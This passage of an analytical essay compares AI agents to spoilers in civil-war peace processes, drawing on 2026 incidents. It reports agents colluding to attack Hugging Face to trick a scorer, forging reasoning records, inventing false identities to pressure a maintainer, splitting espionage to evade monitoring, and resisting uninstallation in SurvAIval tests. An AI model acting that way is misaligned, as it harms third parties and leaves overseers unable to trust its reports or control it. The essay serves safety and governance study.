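In the first, OpenAI meant each agent to work alone on hacking exercises, many of which were impossible to solve as intended. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board in a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

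The second incident happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which agents had open internet access. In ten of them, agents took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project.

### Agents are easy to copy and rename

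Armed groups also split and change their names, but a new group needs recruits, weapons and money, while a copied agent needs none of these. Expelling one agent therefore achieves less than excluding one rebel army, and the number of agents that favor a plan may be a poor measure of its support.

The number of apparent participants can be higher or lower than the number of AI agents involved. In AISI's tests, one agent invented several people and used them to press a software project's maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused. The agent also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them.

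The agents on OpenAI's systems had trouble with names too. One accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action it had not intended. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day at least 19 of them had signed 429 messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

A signature can show that two messages came from the same source, but not that two names belong to different agents. Spoilers are therefore harder to manage when agents can easily create new identities, unless a custodian can tie votes, as well as reputations, to verified principals.

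### Copies can fail together

A procedure that lets a group of 50 agents withstand 16 liars is much safer when agents become liars independently. If each agent independently has a 2% chance of becoming a liar, the chance of having 17 or more liars is less than one in a quadrillion. If 20 of the 50 are copies of one model and have a 2% chance of all becoming liars together, the chance of having 17 or more is at least 2%.

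*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how similar the mistakes of small models are when they make rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly correlated. If *n* answers have errors with correlation *r*, averaging them is only as useful as averaging

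*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent answers. Thirty answers from one model therefore count as about 1.1. The correlation between different models was 0.591, so by the same formula even 30 different models would count as fewer than two.

Choosing models from different developers may help, but the evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Shared Item-Level Error* found no clear difference in overlap between models of the same family and other models. Both papers measured wrong answers, and agents that make the same mistakes won't necessarily obstruct the same agreements.

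The July incidents provide some evidence of how agents behave. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) that when one copy of a model misbehaves in a particular situation, other copies are likely to follow. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of one research model. As the attack spread, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board joined it.

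That figure overstates how likely the model's copies were to misbehave in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and Anderson acknowledges that the ones that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents also encouraged one another, so the attack may have spread by persuasion as well as through a shared flaw.

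AISI's tests support Anderson's argument less well. Anderson describes Anthropic's agents as coordinating while they pressured the maintainer, but AISI attributes the pressure to a single agent using false identities. Only 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 model included an unsanctioned action, and most of those actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

Correlated failures make voting thresholds less reliable, but they can be easier to fix. Retraining one model can correct every copy of it, whereas a peacemaker has to win over each armed faction separately. A custodian that catches one copy obstructing also knows which other agents to check. It should run its monitors on a different model, preferably from a different family, as Anderson recommends.

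### Replacing the agent may not remove the spoiler

Stedman asked whether a party's leader or its followers were behind the obstruction. With an AI agent, there are more places to look.

| Source of the obstruction | What could remove it | Effect of replacing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Retraining it or using another model | Helps only if the new agent runs on a different model |
| The instructions | Rewriting them | None if the new agent gets the same instructions |
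| An intruder | Closing the security hole | Helps until the intruder gets back in |
| The principal | Excluding or restraining the principal | None, because the principal can send another agent |

Anderson's third case involved a hostile principal. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group called GTG-1002 had Anthropic's Claude divide a spying operation into tasks that looked harmless, which other Claude agents then carried out. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the operation when the harm was spread across agents. Inspecting any one of those agents might have revealed nothing suspicious.

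An agent can also pick up a bad goal from another agent. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognized that doing so could cause real harm. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline.

A custodian with full access can separate some of these causes by giving the same instructions to a different model, or different instructions to the same model, and seeing whether the obstruction continues. Nobody could rerun Angola's war with a different leader. A marketplace operator that sees only an agent's messages has more possible causes to consider and few ways to test them.

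### Custodians with the power to stop agents

The UN could not make the Khmer Rouge disarm. AISI, by contrast, ended all the runs within an hour of a security alert, and OpenAI later quarantined the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. A company that runs every agent in a group can also change their instructions, cut their access or restore an earlier version.

A custodian with this power may not use it in time. An internal OpenAI team noticed message-board activity in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the security team rebuilt the package store after an outage and erased the board without understanding its importance. The agents had created another by July 8. OpenAI did not connect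 its agents to the Hugging Face attack until July 20.

As in the UN's failure in Rwanda, people inside the organization had seen warning signs well before it acted on them. But the UN would have needed more troops to act, whereas OpenAI only had to stop its own programs.

Hugging Face was in a weaker position. It could lock the agents out of its systems, as it did on July 13, but it could not shut them down because they were running on OpenAI's computers. Any company whose agents deal with a rival's agents on an open network has the same problem. In a 2025 essay, researchers at SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armed conflict, noted that no framework required or enabled AI companies to test how their agents interact with other companies' agents. Peacekeepers, by contrast, usually have at least the formal consent of the parties that signed the agreement.

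When one company runs all the agents, spoilers are much easier to stop than in a civil war, but they may be harder to stop when nobody has authority over all the agents.

### Do agents fear for their survival?

Many human spoilers fear that they will lose their lives or freedom if peace comes, so peacemakers offer them protection. Evidence of a similar fear in AI agents is limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rated self-preservation "weakly plausible" based on two studies. Both used artificial scenarios that made the threat to the model obvious. In one, harmful action was the only way the model could keep pursuing its goal, so it may have been solving a problem rather than protecting itself.

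*SurvAIval* (2026) varied what an agent stood to lose. When someone asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it resisted in 10% of runs. The rate rose to 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. In another test, agents resisted a cost cut in 51% of runs when it would remove them and in 64% when it would remove an ordinary tool. Across all cases of resistance, agents cited their own fate 37% of the time, their task 30% and other people 19%. Stated reasons don't prove motives, but the differences between scenarios were consistent with the reasons agents gave.

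Some agents in the OpenAI incident risked ending their own runs to gather information for other agents. One went ahead with an experiment after another agent told it to do so only if it accepted "permadeath". These agents often believed they had already lost their chance of a passing score, so they may have thought they had little to lose. Other agents had also pressured some of them.

Fear for survival therefore seems to motivate AI agents less reliably than it motivates rebel leaders. A custodian may find it easier to remove an agent that does not resist, but threatening to shut such an agent down won't deter it, and offering it protection won't win it over. The agent's principal may still fear losing money or secrets, so threats and reassurance may work better on the principal.

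The UN won over RENAMO's leader in Mozambique by appealing to his desire for recognition, but no one has established that AI agents have a comparable desire. A model that learned from human writing could easily produce requests for respect or status. Before treating such a request as evidence of a motive, a custodian would need to find out whether granting it changed the agent's behavior.

### What records and code can reveal

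Peacemakers had to infer intentions from speeches, troop movements and defectors' accounts. Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, and an operator can save it. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 such records and found that agents often recognized they were acting outside their task. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

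The agents had also learned to forge parts of these records. About 7% contained false entries in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, not human investigators. The forgeries that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests, but more careful ones could have escaped notice.

The records were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on other AI agents to search them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. In an agreement between rival companies, a custodian may not get the records at all.

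Reading an agent's code would not establish what it intends to do, because most of its behavior comes from the numbers inside its language model, which nobody can read like a contract. Simpler programs can still make some promises credible, for example by holding a buyer's payment and releasing it when the goods arrive. A government that promises not to attack a disarmed rebel army has no equivalent way to bind itself.

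Binding commitments can help spoilers too. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* lists the malicious use of such commitments among the risks from groups of agents. Suppose two agents have to divide 100 credits, and one proves that its code will reject any share below 90. The other agent does better by accepting 10 credits than by getting nothing. If both make the same commitment, they can't reach a deal. A custodian might therefore let agents bind themselves to pay or to stay under a cap, but not to reject every offer below a certain level.

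### Faster attacks and second chances

RENAMO's three-month boycott gave the UN time to respond. On OpenAI's systems, over 50 agents found the message board within hours of its first message, and hundreds joined the attack on Hugging Face in one day. One agent announced a risky plan and invited others to veto it, then went ahead after about 40 seconds. Human mediators can't work at that speed, so a custodian has to set limits on spending and access in advance and have software enforce them.

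Spoilers among AI agents are also easier to study than spoilers in civil wars, and some of their damage is easier to repair. An operator can restore damaged files, or rerun a failed negotiation with one rule changed and compare the results. The operator can also let a suspected spoiler continue in a sealed copy of the system to see what it does.

Operators can undo agents' actions only while the effects stay inside the system. During the OpenAI incident, agents copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Deleting the dataset could not remove any copies already downloaded. Operators can reduce this danger by requiring human approval for actions they can't undo, such as publishing data or making large payments.

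### Agreements between companies and governments

Agreements about AI are closer to peace agreements because their parties are human organizations. These organizations can't copy themselves, their leaders face internal rivals, and a new leader may break a predecessor's promise. They also struggle to make credible promises, since a company that delays a risky model has to trust that its competitors won't release one first. National courts can enforce some promises between companies, but no higher authority can enforce promises between governments.

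A recent example is the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the French president's office published on November 9. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies as signers. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, listed nine of each. The signers promised to develop a common way of evaluating the most advanced models and to share information about serious incidents. Developers also promised to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use.

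The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). This doesn't make them spoilers. A party may decline to sign because it dislikes the terms or prefers a different agreement. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, and Google later joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing a separate set of commitments, the Dumfries House Principles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

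A party could prefer another agreement, such as the voluntary accord from September described in Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). It could also hold out for stricter terms, such as the mandatory testing that 21 countries and the European Commission had called for that month (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

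A non-signer would become a spoiler if it tried to defeat the agreement by pressing others to withdraw or helping developers evade the promised evaluations. It could also weaken the agreement unintentionally by releasing powerful models with few precautions, because signers might feel they had to do the same to compete. The signers would need a plan for this, but calling the non-signer a spoiler could make it less willing to join later.

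A signer can also be a spoiler, and would be hard to identify without clear terms and someone to judge compliance. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a developer that refused an evaluation could argue that it had kept its promise. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and its signers agreed only to explore whether they needed a mechanism for cooperating on incidents.

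The declaration remains open to new signers, much like the departing-train strategy in Cambodia. Like the shared database, sharing warnings about incidents can work without the holdouts. A limit on how powerful AI systems may become is more like the fishing pact, because one developer outside the agreement could exceed the limit.

### Is the record of peace processes worth using?

One reason to set the civil war record aside is that, for many questions, there is better evidence than Stedman's five cases. Computer scientists can prove how many liars a procedure will withstand, and researchers can run hundreds of trials with the kind of agent that a custodian has to manage.

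A more serious objection is that the record starts from agreements that the custodian wants to save. In the OpenAI incident, the agents' cooperation was the danger. One agent refused to join the attack because it recognized the activity as malicious. To the agents on the message board it was a holdout, but OpenAI would have been better off if more agents had refused. A custodian that had learned only to protect cooperation from spoilers could have mistaken the agent that refused for a spoiler.

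Civil wars still provide evidence that most experiments with AI agents do not, because Savimbi and the leaders of the Khmer Rouge chose their own aims, adapted for years and had a great deal to lose. In most of the experiments, researchers wrote the spoiler's aims into its instructions and ended the test within a few dozen rounds.

The record of peace processes also shows how custodians fail, and custodians are still mostly human organizations. OpenAI's staff had warning signs and the power to stop their agents, but a theorem about voting would not have led them to take those signs seriously. The peace-process cases are a better guide to such mistakes than to an AI agent's goals.
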